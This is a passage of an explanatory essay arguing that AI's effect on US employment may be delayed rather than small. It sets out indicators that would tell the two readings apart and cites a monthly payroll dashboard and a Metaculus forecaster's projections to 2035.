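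Reports that AI hasn't reduced employment may mean that the effects haven't arrived yet. Most firms that use AI have changed nothing about how they work, and electric motors brought factories large gains only after decades, once owners had rebuilt the factories around them. Firms also tend to cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, so the first sign may be fewer openings for young workers, and the payroll data show a gap there. A manager who hires two graduates instead of three may not report that AI reduced employment.

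Total employment can't soon show whether early adoption figures forecast what happens to jobs. BLS's projection for 2024 missed the actual number of jobs by 9.4 million. If AI removed 0.7% of American jobs, as the executives expect for their own firms, the loss would be about 1.1 million. Ordinary errors in forecasts that ignore AI are several times larger than that, so comparing total employment with such a forecast would tell us very little about AI's effect.

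The adoption rate can't settle it either, since it would keep rising in both cases. The figures below would look different.

| Figure | If the effects are small | If the effects are late |
|---|---|---|
| Firms where AI has taken over a large number of tasks | Stay a tiny share | Keep multiplying |
| Firms reporting cuts, compared with firms reporting increases | Stay about equal | Cuts pull ahead, first at firms using AI in many functions |
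| Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | Stops widening, or closes when hiring recovers | Keeps widening and spreads to older workers |
| Output and hours worked in industries that use AI heavily | Rise and fall together | Output grows while hours don't |
| Later jobs and pay of people leaving exposed occupations | Like those of other job changers | Worse than those of other job changers |

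The payroll gap is the easiest of these to follow, because Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports it every month by age and exposure. Output and hours are harder to interpret. If output rises while hours stay flat, the cause may be AI or the end of a recession. Comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it late would help, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities. Finding out what happened to the people who left would take longest, because researchers would have to follow the same workers for years.

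Forecasters who look further ahead mostly combine both readings. In the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on the forecasting site Metaculus, one contributor's median forecast has US employment up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. The 2027 figure is only slightly below the existing trend because the contributor expects slow adoption to delay the effects. For five to ten years ahead, the contributor is "extremely uncertain", mainly about how governments will respond and how quickly workers will adjust.
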